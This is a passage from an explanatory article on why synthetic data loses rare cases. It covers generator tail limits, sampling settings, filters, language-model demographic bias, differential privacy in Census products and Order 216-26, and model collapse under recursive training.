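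For example, suppose the cost of an emergency visit exceeds t thousand dollars with probability 1/t², so one visit in 10,000 costs more than $100,000. A generator with M = 10 that turns a noise value of zero into a cost of $1,000 needs a noise value of at least 9.9 to produce a cost above $100,000. A normal distribution produces a value that large less than once in 10²² draws.

Jaini and colleagues also showed the effect in practice. They trained a generator called Real-NVP on heavy-tailed data and measured how heavy the tails were, with higher numbers meaning heavier. The real data scored 0.81, while the generator's input noise and the data it generated both scored 0.15.

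If a generator's input noise has a fixed maximum, its output has one too. *Pareto GAN* (2021) trained a GAN with bounded noise on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, which are very heavy-tailed, and every generated value was between −15 and 15. A standard Cauchy variable falls outside that range about 4% of the time.

*Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026) argues that the limit applies to diffusion models as well as GANs, because each step of their sampling is Lipschitz. Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, gets around the limit by compressing the data with a logarithm before training and reversing the compression after generation. The reversal is exponential, so it isn't Lipschitz and can turn a light tail into a heavy one.

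The theorem applies only to rare cases with extreme numbers, such as huge bills or laboratory values far outside the usual range. It doesn't explain why a generator would lose a pregnant patient with a torn aorta, whose age and blood pressure may be ordinary. A larger M also moves the shortage to more extreme values, so a generator may be accurate over the range that matters for a particular task.

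### Settings that favour typical output

Even a generator that has learned the rare cases may not produce them, because users often choose settings that trade variety for quality.

Language models write by repeatedly drawing the next word fragment from a list of probabilities. A setting called *temperature* changes these probabilities before each draw:

new probability of option i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

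At a sampling temperature (T) of 1, the model uses its own probabilities. A lower temperature shifts probability from unlikely options to likely ones. Suppose a model is writing cases of torn aorta and correctly gives the patient an 8% chance of being pregnant. At T = 0.5, that chance falls to 0.75%, so 50 cases would include 0.4 pregnant patients on average instead of four.

*Truncation* removes unlikely options completely. A common version keeps only the likeliest options needed to reach a chosen total probability. If that total is 90% and "not pregnant" has a probability of 92%, no other option is kept, and the model never writes about a pregnant patient. This is reasonable when generating one plausible case, but over thousands of cases it removes the whole group. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2025) cites a study in which generated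 images closely followed the racial mix of the training data, and truncation made the existing imbalance worse.

Diffusion models start with random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. Most use *guidance* to make the image fit the user's request more closely. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the request and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = γ × (prediction with request) + (1 − γ) × (prediction without request)

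With γ = 1 there is no exaggeration, and larger values push the image harder towards the request. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes the result as roughly a sharpened distribution that gives each image x a weight of p(x) × p(request | x)ʷ. With w = 1, this is the ordinary distribution of images that fit the request.

Suppose the request is for a collapsed lung, and a textbook X-ray fits it with a probability of 0.9 and an unusual one with 0.3. At w = 1, these probabilities favour the textbook image by a factor of 3. At w = 4, the factor is 81, so the unusual X-ray is 27 times rarer relative to the textbook one than at w = 1.

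*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) divides the loss into stages. Early in generation, guidance steers images away from the weaker modes, and later it makes images within each mode more alike. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solved the equations exactly for a simplified model. In their solution, guidance exaggerates the features of each cluster and concentrates images around the image the model would produce from zero noise. This concentration has a limit, and they found only limited collapse in large image models.

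Users can't get good images of rare cases simply by reversing the settings. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) found that naively steering a diffusion model towards unlikely images produced rare variants, but with much worse image quality.

### Filters that remove unusual records

Producers often generate more data than they need and discard what looks wrong. The filter may be a set of rules or a model that scores how plausible each record is. Either can discard a valid record because it is unusual.

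A filter might reject synthetic patients who have an aortic dissection (a torn aorta) but no chest pain, because the textbook symptom is missing. Alter and colleagues reported that 20% of real dissections occur without chest pain, so this filter would delete a fifth of the dissection cases even if the generator reproduced real patients perfectly.

A filter can discard most of the rare cases with little effect on its overall rejection rate. If it rejects 1% of ordinary visits and 60% of visits for torn aortas, it discards only 1.03% of the file but cuts the number of torn aortas from 50 to 20.

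Loosening the filter also lets through more mistakes. Generators make more errors where they have seen few examples, so unusual records are more likely to be wrong. A score based on how common a record is can't separate real exceptions from mistakes. Telling them apart takes outside knowledge, such as a doctor's knowledge that a dissection can be painless.

### Language models asked to invent patients

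People can also create synthetic patients by prompting a language model to generate a patient description without giving it any source data. This usually produces a typical patient, so repeating the prompt a thousand times produces mostly typical patients.

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for 1,000 patient descriptions for each of 18 conditions, using ten prompts. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in Black people and in women, 966 of the 1,000 patients were Black and 810 were Black women. GPT-4 exaggerated a real difference in risk so much that it generated very few patients from other groups.

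Zack and colleagues found no substantial difference between temperatures from 0 to 1, so low temperature doesn't explain this result. The model's probabilities were already too narrow. Asking the model to consider how common the disease was in each group didn't help much either, and asking it to avoid bias produced too many women and Black patients for every disease.

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason before answering. They generated 36,000 descriptions and counted a condition as seriously misrepresented if the share of any racial group was off by more than 20 percentage points:

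| Model | Conditions seriously misrepresented by race | Median excess of Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Zack and colleagues) | 67% | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 78% | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 31 points |

Docking and colleagues read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning records, which contained phrases such as "more prevalent in" but no prevalence figures. Reasoning may therefore strengthen the stereotype, though the sample is small. The comparison with GPT-4 relies on the earlier published results. Both newer models date from early 2025, so current models may do better or worse.

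The problem seems to vary between models. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* found that GPT-4 generated too many men for 93% of cardiovascular conditions, and the later GPT-4o for 73%. Liu, Zheng and colleagues' *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese models. Baichuan generated no ethnic-minority patients for hypertension, diabetes or hepatitis B, while Qwen generated about twice as many as it should have.

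The narrowing can remove very large groups. Veenhuizen and O'Malley asked two smaller OpenAI models to generate 250 UK patients each, and neither produced anyone under 25 or over 56. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, 53% of people were either under 25 or at least 60. A random sample of 250 people from that population would have about a 1 in 10⁸² chance of including none of them. One of the models also used only nine different full names for its 250 patients.

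These studies counted patients by age, sex and ethnicity, so they don't directly measure the loss of rare medical cases. But a model that leaves out half the population when asked for a patient is unlikely to include a 1-in-25,000 combination unless someone requests it. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026), which used no real data, warns that its output may reflect average cases instead of the long tail of real ones.

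### What more data or a better model can fix

Generating more synthetic records makes a file less likely to miss a rare case, while collecting more real records gives the generator more examples to learn from. The hospitals could easily generate a million visits and expect about 40 pregnant patients with torn aortas. The file would almost certainly include at least one such patient, but all of them would be based on the same four people.

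| Cause | Do more real records help? | Does a better generator help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few synthetic records | No, but a longer synthetic file does | No |
| Case absent from the source data | Yes | Only if it brings in outside knowledge |
| Smoothing | Yes, if the generator can represent the difference | Yes, if there are enough records to learn the difference |
| Mode dropping | Not reliably | Yes, especially with a different training objective |
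| Tails that are too light | No | Only if the noise or the transformation changes |
| Temperature, truncation and guidance | No | No, the user has to change the settings |
| Filters | Only if they improve the filter | Partly, because fewer errors make a looser filter possible |
| Typical patients from language models | Possibly, if the model learns from them | Not reliably so far |

When real records do help, a generator may need many of them. Hospitals would need records of 25 million visits to give it 1,000 cases of pregnant patients with torn aortas.

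## Why protecting individuals removes rare records

Privacy protection limits how much the output can depend on any one person, and a better generator cannot remove that limit. A pattern shared by thousands of patients passes through almost unchanged, because it would look the same without any one of them. But a pattern that comes from only four patients depends heavily on each one, so protecting them means weakening the pattern.

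### Differential privacy and the limit for groups

*Differential privacy* makes this aim exact. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset without one person's record. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as training a generator and drawing a synthetic file from it. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set of possible outputs E,

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ E)

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε is the *privacy budget*. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. At ε = 1 it can multiply the probability by up to 2.7, and at ε = 5 by up to 148. A smaller ε gives stronger protection and requires more noise.

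The guarantee concerns one person, but it also implies a limit for groups. Take k records out of the dataset one at a time, and write Dⱼ for what remains after j removals. Each removal changes the probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₁) ∈ E) ≤ e^(2ε) × P(M(D₂) ∈ E) ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × P(M(Dₖ) ∈ E)

In the emergency department example, let E be the event that the synthetic file contains at least one pregnant patient with a torn aorta. Suppose that a generator that never saw the four real patients would produce such a file 1% of the time. Having seen them, it can do so at most e^(4ε) × 1% of the time. The table also gives the ceiling for a pattern that comes from 50 patients, with the same 1% starting point:

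| Privacy budget ε | Highest possible chance, 4 patients | Highest possible chance, 50 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 7% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 55% | almost 100% |
| 2 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Where the formula gives more than 100%, the ceiling in the table comes from applying the guarantee to the opposite event, that the file contains no such patient.

These ceilings hold for every possible method. They depend on the number of such patients, not their share of the data, so with 1,000 of them the ceilings would not matter at any ε in the table.

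The 1% is an assumption, and a generator can start from a higher figure without using the four patients. If it gives pregnant patients the same risk of a torn aorta as everyone else, a file of 100,000 visits has about a 37% chance of containing at least one such case, even when the four are missing from the source data. However, the synthetic patients would then have the symptoms of patients who weren't pregnant. Differential privacy restricts what a generator learns from the four, but knowledge from medical textbooks uses none of the privacy budget.

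The privacy definition allows a private generator to preserve the 50 cases of torn aortas, but it can still lose them because of how it spreads its noise.

### How noise treats small counts

The simplest way to make a count private is to add *Laplace noise*, a random number with density e^(−|x|/b) / (2b), where the scale b is the average size of the noise. One person changes a count by at most 1, so noise of scale 1/ε is enough. At ε = 1, a count of 50 might come out as 49 or 52, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

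But a generator needs many counts, and every patient contributes to many of them. If a procedure releases one table with budget ε₁ and another with ε₂, the two factors multiply, so the total budget is ε₁ + ε₂. A generator that measures 100 tables with a total budget of 1 has only 0.01 for each, so the noise has a scale of 100. That noise barely changes a count of 20,000 patients with chest pain, but a count of 50 torn aortas might come out as 180 or −60. More careful accounting, under a slightly weaker guarantee, can cut the noise by more than half in this example, but the noise is still about as large as the count of torn aortas.

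Private generators therefore measure few tables. AIM and MST, two of the generators that Andrey and colleagues tested without noise, normally select some tables, add noise to them, fit a model to the noisy tables and draw records from the model. A table that crosses pregnancy with a rare diagnosis improves the overall fit only a little, so these generators are unlikely to select it.

Generators built from neural networks usually get their privacy guarantee from modified training. For each record, the computer calculates a *gradient*, the change to the network that would make it fit that record better. It shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, adds up the gradients for a batch of records, adds noise to the sum and updates the network. An unusual record tends to have a long gradient because the network fits it badly. If the limit is 1, a record of a sprained ankle with a gradient of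 length 0.5 keeps its full effect, while a record of a torn aorta with a gradient of length 10 loses nine-tenths of its effect.

#### Thresholds remove small groups

Because a rare combination can give away a real person just by appearing, as in Reiter's example, producers often discard every row whose noisy count falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the noise has a scale of 1. The four pregnant patients stay in the table only if the noise is at least 6:

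P(noise ≥ 6) = ½ × e^(−6) ≈ 0.12%

The row disappears more than 99.8% of the time. A count of 50 practically never falls below the threshold.

#### Setting negative counts to zero invents people

Noise makes some counts negative, and a file cannot contain −2 patients, so producers commonly set negative counts to zero. This removes the downward errors and keeps the upward ones. For a cell with a true count of c,

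average published count = c + (b/2) × e^(−c/b)

With b = 1, an empty cell gains half a record on average. A cell with one person gains 0.18, and a cell with four gains less than 0.01. The error is therefore concentrated in cells with few or no people, which make up most of a detailed table.

Suppose the hospitals divide pregnant patients with torn aortas into 200 cells by age, symptoms and time of arrival. The four real patients fall in four different cells, leaving 196 empty. Noise and correction put about 98 invented patients in the empty cells, and the group grows from 4 to about 103. Its symptoms become almost random because the invented patients are spread evenly over combinations that no real patient had.

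The same noise can delete a small group or inflate it, depending on what the producer does afterwards. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2022) reports both outcomes among private generators.

### The commuting map

The US Census Bureau ran into the problem of empty cells with OnTheMap, an online map of where American workers live and work. OnTheMap was the first large public product to use a form of differential privacy. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues (2008) describe the method in *Privacy: Theory Meets Practice on the Map*.

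For each workplace area, the generator estimates how likely a worker is to live in each census block and then draws synthetic workers from those probabilities. To hide individuals, it adds imaginary workers to every possible home block before it estimates anything. The number it needs follows from the definition. Suppose a single real worker lives in some block, the generator adds α imaginary workers there, and it then draws m synthetic workers. The output that would reveal most about the real worker is one that places all m of them in that block. Moving the real worker's home elsewhere makes this output less likely by a factor of (α + m)/α. Keeping that factor below e^ε requires

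α ≥ m / (e^ε − 1)

For a workplace with 20 synthetic workers and ε = 1, that is about 12 imaginary workers per home block. The United States has around eight million blocks, so the 20 real workers would be outnumbered by some 93 million imaginary ones. Almost every synthetic worker would live in a random part of the country.

Machanavajjhala and colleagues made the map usable in two ways. They weakened the guarantee so that it could fail with a very small probability, and set ε at 8.6. They also reduced the number of places that needed imaginary workers, in part by merging blocks into larger areas beyond the 90th percentile of commuting distance.

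The coarsening works well for most users. A town planning a bus route needs to know where people who travel ten miles live, and their records keep that detail. The longest tenth of commutes lose it. A worker who drives 150 miles each way still appears in the data, but without a precise location. Someone studying such commutes would lose the detail they needed, though they could at least read in the documentation where the coarsening begins.

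### Small populations in the 2020 Census

The Bureau later applied differential privacy to a much larger product. For the censuses from 1990 to 2010, it had relied mainly on *swapping*, which exchanges the characteristics of some households with those of others. The privacy researcher Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau then found that outsiders could reconstruct individual records from the published tables. The Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that prevented this.

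Unusual people were most at risk. In *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023), Abowd, Adams and colleagues reconstructed the records of 97 million people perfectly from published tables. For 3.4 million residents whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one in their block, an attacker could infer race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy. Ruggles and Van Riper (2022) had objected, in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, that guessing would produce many of the matches in the Bureau's earlier experiments. This objection is fair for typical residents, but someone who always guesses the most common race in a block will be wrong about every resident of a different race.

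The 2020 method, TopDown, adds noise to tables for every level of geography, from the nation to the block. It then searches for whole, non-negative numbers that are close to the noisy ones and add up correctly. The Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine seats in Congress, as Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports. If removing negative numbers raises small counts on average, larger counts in the same state have to fall to keep the total unchanged.

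Critics tested trial versions that applied the method to 2010 data. Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery (2020), in *How Differential Privacy Will Affect Our Understanding of Health Disparities in the United States*, recalculated death rates using the altered population counts and found that the rates changed dramatically for racial and ethnic minorities in small and rural areas. A death rate divides deaths by population, so an error of ten people changes the rate far more in a group of 40 than in a city. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Differential Privacy for Census Data and Its Impact on Redistricting*, found that a later version moved people out of racially and politically mixed precincts and into more uniform ones. They suspected that the Bureau had tuned the method for accuracy on an area's largest racial group.

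The Bureau responded partly by raising the total privacy budget from 12.2, in the version that Kenny and colleagues tested, to 19.61 in the final one, of which 17.14 went to data on people. It also advised users to combine blocks rather than rely on single ones, so that errors would cancel. This advice is more useful to someone drawing an electoral district than to someone who wants to know about one small settlement.

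A privacy budget of 17.14 allows a single record to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 28 million, so the formal guarantee barely limits what the tables can reveal about anyone. The remaining errors in small places come from dividing the budget among a huge number of tables.

*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (2024), by the same research group (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues), compared the final method with swapping and found the two about equally accurate. The errors from both were generally no larger than other errors in the census, but could be substantial in places with few people. This weakens the claim that differential privacy damaged the census as a whole, and suggests that figures for small places had been distorted for decades. Desfontaines argues that the 2020 figures did lose accuracy, but that the errors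 also became much more visible, so demographers could no longer ignore that their data was noisy.

### Order 216-26

On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise. Its Department Administrative Order 216-26, published as the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), covers all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It ranks the methods they may use:

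1. *Coarsening*, which means rounding values, merging categories or publishing ranges, is the preferred method.
2. *Suppression*, which means withholding values, is a last resort for cases where the law forbids coarsening or coarsening would largely defeat the purpose of the product.
3. *Noise infusion*, which the order defines as adding random values to certain entries, is forbidden.

The order leaves the legal duty of confidentiality in place, so the agencies must provide the same protection with fewer methods. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has aligned its policy with the order.

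#### How the order treats synthetic data

The order's text does not mention synthetic data. The Census Bureau supplied the interpretation in August, and its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* classes both swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion. Before the order, synthetic data was one of ten approaches the Bureau considered for protecting block populations in 2030, according to its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*.

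Whether the ban applies depends on what the synthetic data are for. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, summarises a July document from the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board. Staff may still use synthetic data to fill in missing answers, model small areas, run simulations and help outsiders develop code for a validation server. They may not use synthesis as the final protection for a published product. Hart's example is replacing sensitive values in the American Community Survey, which is close to what Little proposed in 1993.

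A fully synthetic file like the one Freiman and colleagues tested may therefore remain only as a tool for preparing programs for validation. Brookings' *What's the noise?* lists the SIPP Synthetic Beta and its validation process among the exemptions.

Jarosz and colleagues report that the Bureau still permits random subsampling and probabilistic rounding, which leave the underlying records intact. Probabilistic rounding might turn a count of 4 into 5 with 80% probability and into 0 otherwise, which keeps the average at 4. Hart adds that each use requires approval and that the Bureau excludes it for the 2030 Census.

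#### Supporters and opponents

The Department defends the order on grounds of accuracy. The Census Bureau cites concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy, and calls the order a positive shift. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, described it at a statisticians' conference in August as a blunt statement that the Bureau will publish "more or less what it's collected". Brookings reports that supporters also consider the older methods more transparent and easier to understand. Hart, who heads the Data Foundation and attended the session, argues that how much risk to accept is a policy decision, and that the Bureau had long presented the choice of ε as a technical one.

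Many data users oppose the order, including some who had criticised the 2020 method, according to the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026). The association expects rural and tribal areas to lose the most. Even county figures may be hard to publish for the 33 Kansas counties with fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. North Carolina's budget office (OSBM, 2026) notes that the Bureau developed noise methods from the 1970s onwards to publish more about small places. Desfontaines predicts that future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or very unsafe. In *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, Johnson and Bowen see a return towards the standards of the 1980 Census, which the Bureau itself has called insufficient.

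The 1980 redistricting file gives some evidence of how much detail the census would lose by returning to that year's approach. Bureau officials told the August session that it was the last such file without noise. It had less detail on race and no count of people of voting age, and it covered blocks in only some areas. Jarosz and colleagues also report that leaked plans for 2030 cite the order as grounds for dropping questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. If the census stops recording a group, that group cannot appear in any table, whatever the method of protection.

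The opponents' strongest argument is that removing noise does not bring back the true numbers. Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the session, said of the change, "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable." Jarosz and colleagues found that officials offered anecdotes but no solid research showing that the ban would improve accuracy. Jarosz is vice president of APDU, so these two critiques are not fully independent.

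#### Where the order stands

The new policy's first effect was to delay the 2025 one-year estimates from the American Community Survey. The Bureau postponed them in August while it looked for methods that complied, according to its *Updates* (2026). The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, complained to the Department in September. The estimates came out on 29 October, and a post by Census State Data Centers (2026) describes them as the survey's first release under the policy.

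That release was a mild test for small groups, because the main one-year tables cover only places with at least 65,000 people. The five-year estimates cover areas as small as neighbourhoods. The Census Bureau (2026) announced on 4 December that it was working towards publishing the next set in January 2027. Four of the five years in that set will still have the older protection, and the 2029 file will be the first five-year file without any noise. The Bureau plans a demonstration product for the 2030 Census in mid-2027.

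The commuting map and related products use employment records from the states, and about a dozen of the states' agreements with the Bureau require noise. The Bureau will continue to add noise to these products until the parties revise those agreements.

### Visible gaps and hidden errors

One argument for the order, as Hart reports it, is that users can see the effects of coarsening and suppression more easily than those of noise. This matters for rare cases. The table shows how different treatments would handle the row for the four pregnant patients, assuming the whole budget of ε = 1 goes to this one table:

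| Treatment | What the hospitals publish |
|---|---|
| Suppression of counts below 10 | A blank |
| Merging pregnant and other patients | 50 torn aortas, with no information on pregnancy |
| Rounding to the nearest 10 | 0 |
| Noise of scale 1 | A number between 2 and 6 in 86% of cases |
| Noise of scale 1 with a threshold of 10 | Almost always no row |

Suppression leaves a visible blank, which shows a team that some patients are missing, so the team can ask for their data or look elsewhere. Noise distorts the data without leaving a blank, and a complete synthetic file gives no sign that patients are missing. Only readers who know the rounding rule can detect rounding, because a count rounded to zero looks the same as a true zero.

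Openness can mean losing more information, though. In this table, plain noise preserves more information about the four patients than any other treatment. APDU says more generally that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding. An agency can also publish the scale of the noise so that users can calculate a margin of error, but that calculation gets much harder once the agency has corrected the noisy numbers or turned them into synthetic records.

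Suppression also tends to spread. If the hospitals withhold the 4 but publish the 46 other patients and the total of 50, anyone can work out the 4 by subtraction. The hospitals therefore have to withhold a second number, and in a large table this can mean withholding many counts that would have been safe to publish on their own.

Training a generator on the merged table can also hide a gap that was visible before. The generator will assign pregnant patients the average risk, and a developer who receives only the synthetic file can't tell that the hospitals withheld anything.

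### Outliers that are either exposed or missing

*Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2022) tested whether synthetic data could avoid this trade-off, which once seemed possible because no synthetic record belongs to a real person. The study used hospital records from Texas, a file of census incomes, and five generators, two of which were designed to satisfy differential privacy.

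Their test imitates an attacker who knows a person's record and wants to find out whether it was in the source data:

1. Choose a target record, either an outlier or a random one.
2. Train the generator many times, sometimes with the target in the source data and sometimes without it.
3. Train a classifier to recognise from the synthetic output which of the two happened.
4. Apply the classifier to new synthetic files and measure how often it is right.

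Without differential privacy, the generators left some outliers exposed, because including them changed the output enough for the classifier to detect their presence. The private generators gave better protection but lost more of the information in the data. For outliers, a release either reveals their presence or fails to reproduce what makes them unusual. Stadler and colleagues also found that nobody could predict which features a generator would keep. Traditional methods that delete or coarsen unusual records gave at least as good a trade-off between privacy and retained information, and their effects were easier to predict.

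The label "differentially private" was not always reliable either. The published code for the private generators read each variable's range directly from the real data, so one extreme value could affect the output without noise to hide it.

Most of this conflict follows from the definition of differential privacy. Suppose a generator would produce a certain unusual record 1% of the time when the patient is not in the source data, and the hospitals want it to appear 90% of the time when the patient is. That is a 90-fold increase, so ε must be at least ln(90), or about 4.5. Finding the record in the synthetic file is then strong evidence that the patient was in the source data. An attacker who previously thought the chances were even would now be 99% sure.

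A pattern is easier to preserve privately when several patients share it. If four patients share it, the generator can reach the same 90% with an ε of about 1.1, and if 50 do, an ε of 0.09 is enough in principle. The file can then show that such patients exist while revealing little about any one of them. A single outlier lacks this advantage, and some proposals would reduce its influence further. For example, *risk-equalized privacy* would give the records most at risk less weight in training.

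## What happens when models are trained on earlier models' output

A synthetic file can become the training data for another generator. The outside team might train a generator on the hospitals' synthetic visits, and another company might train a third on the team's output. This can also happen by accident, when developers collect training data from the web or medical records that contain AI-written text. Any round can lose rare cases, and the next generator can't learn the cases that the previous one dropped. Over several rounds, this leads to model collapse.

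### Why a lost category stays lost

If a generator reproduces every share in its source data perfectly, and each generation draws 100,000 visits from the previous 100,000, each record leaves one copy on average. By chance, some records leave two or three copies and others leave none. The number of copies nearly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so a record has a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of leaving none.

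Mathematicians call this a *branching process*. Let qₜ be the probability that a record has no descendants left after t generations. If the record leaves k copies, all k lines die out within the next t generations with probability qₜᵏ. Averaging over the possible values of k gives

qₜ₊₁ = e^(qₜ − 1), with q₀ = 0

The lines of the four pregnant patients with torn aortas are almost independent, so the probability that all four are gone after t generations is about qₜ⁴. For all 50 patients with torn aortas, the probability is about qₜ⁵⁰.

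| Generations | All 4 lines extinct | All 50 lines extinct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | almost 0% |
| 4 | 22% | almost 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 86% | 15% |

If a model only copies records from an earlier model's output, a rare type of patient with four records can disappear from the data, and further copying can't bring it back. A model that pools information across patients may still produce a patient of that type, but with other patients' symptoms.

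The expected number of such patients remains four in every generation, so the average across chains doesn't show this loss. After ten generations, half of all chains have no such patients, and the rest have about eight on average.

Real generators lose rare cases faster than this. If a strict filter or a low temperature halves the expected number of these patients in each generation, the chance that none remain after four generations rises from 22% to 84%.

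### Where the term comes from

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues formalised model collapse in a 2023 preprint and published their results in *Nature* in 2024. They attributed it to three kinds of error, which *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists as statistical approximation error (too few samples), functional expressivity error (a model that can't represent the true distribution) and functional approximation error (imperfect learning). They also distinguished two stages. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the distribution, where the rare cases are. In late collapse, it blends different modes until its output barely resembles the original data.

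A simple demonstration starts by fitting a normal distribution to n numbers from real data and drawing n new numbers from it. Each later round does the same using only the numbers from the round before. Over many rounds, the spread of the numbers shrinks towards zero, so extreme values vanish, and the mean drifts away from its original value.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text and then trained a series of successors on generated text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, point out that the error on real text rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models mostly produced text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. The models did get worse, but by much less than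 popular accounts of models becoming useless suggest.

Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. Several are based on average error on real data, and another on the disappearance of rare data. A model can therefore collapse under one definition but not another, which explains much of the dispute over whether keeping real data prevents collapse.

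### Keeping the real data

In the early experiments, each generation's output replaced all the previous data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that data usually accumulate instead, because older data stay on the internet after a model is trained. They compared replacement with accumulation in language models trained on children's stories, diffusion models of molecules, and variational autoencoders trained on photographs of faces.

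Replacing the original data with synthetic data made all three kinds of model worse. When synthetic data was added to the original data instead, the language models' error stayed level or fell, and the molecule models' error stayed roughly constant. Language models trained on equally large but fully synthetic datasets still deteriorated, though more slowly, so the benefit did not come only from having more data.

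A linear regression shows why. Suppose each generation fits a model with d inputs, uses it to produce T new data points with random noise of variance σ², and passes them on. The expected error after n generations is

replacing: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

accumulating: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When data accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error as the first batch's did. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the squared error is 10 times the first generation's if each batch replaces the last, and 1.55 times if the batches accumulate.

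This limit applies to the average error, so particular features can still disappear. With accumulation, the faces in the generated photographs still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. The error also continued to rise slowly.

In the hospital example, accumulation keeps the four real patients in the training data, but they can still become a much smaller share of it. If the hospitals add nine synthetic files with no such patients, the share falls from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 250,000. A developer who then trains on a random tenth of the million visits has a 66% chance of missing all four.

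Adding new real records, by contrast, can bring back a case that has disappeared. Suppose half of each generation's 100,000 visits are new real ones and half are copied from the previous generation. The chance that a given generation has no pregnant patient with a torn aorta then settles at about 3%, and any such absence lasts only until another real case arrives.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

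Most researchers now agree that training only on the previous model's output produces worse models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable in that case. Researchers still disagree about how much real data is enough to prevent collapse and how well that data protects rare cases.

*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites conflicting results on mixing real and synthetic data. In some studies, a small proportion of synthetic data caused significant damage, while in others mixing reduced or prevented collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough to prevent collapse, and that prevention takes more human data than earlier work implied. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), the large amount of synthetic data that accumulation brings in leaves the final model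 worse than one trained only on real data.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on each other's output. A model can avoid collapse even if it trains only on synthetic data, provided that the model supplying that data learns only from stable sources. If ten outside teams all train on files from the hospitals' original generator, each team suffers one round of loss, whereas the last team suffers ten if each trains on the previous team's output.

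Schaeffer and colleagues take the most reassuring position. When each generation resamples the last, the expected time until only one category remains is proportional to the number of records times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the starting distribution. They calculate that, with a dataset as large as the public internet, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

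This is little comfort for rare cases, because a rare category disappears long before total collapse. In the branching calculation, a category with four records has an even chance of surviving for ten generations, whether the whole file has 100,000 records or a trillion. Each additional starting record adds roughly three generations to the time before the chance of survival falls to even. Schaeffer and colleagues predict that some rare data and modes will be lost, though they don't know how many or how quickly. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so this concession comes partly from someone who has defended accumulation.

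In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) tested a rare group directly. They trained generators for six rounds on datasets of 128 records, each a mix of fresh real data and the previous generator's output. They added random noise to the synthetic records before reusing some or all of them. They tracked the rare group as a whole and its *core*, the most typical examples.

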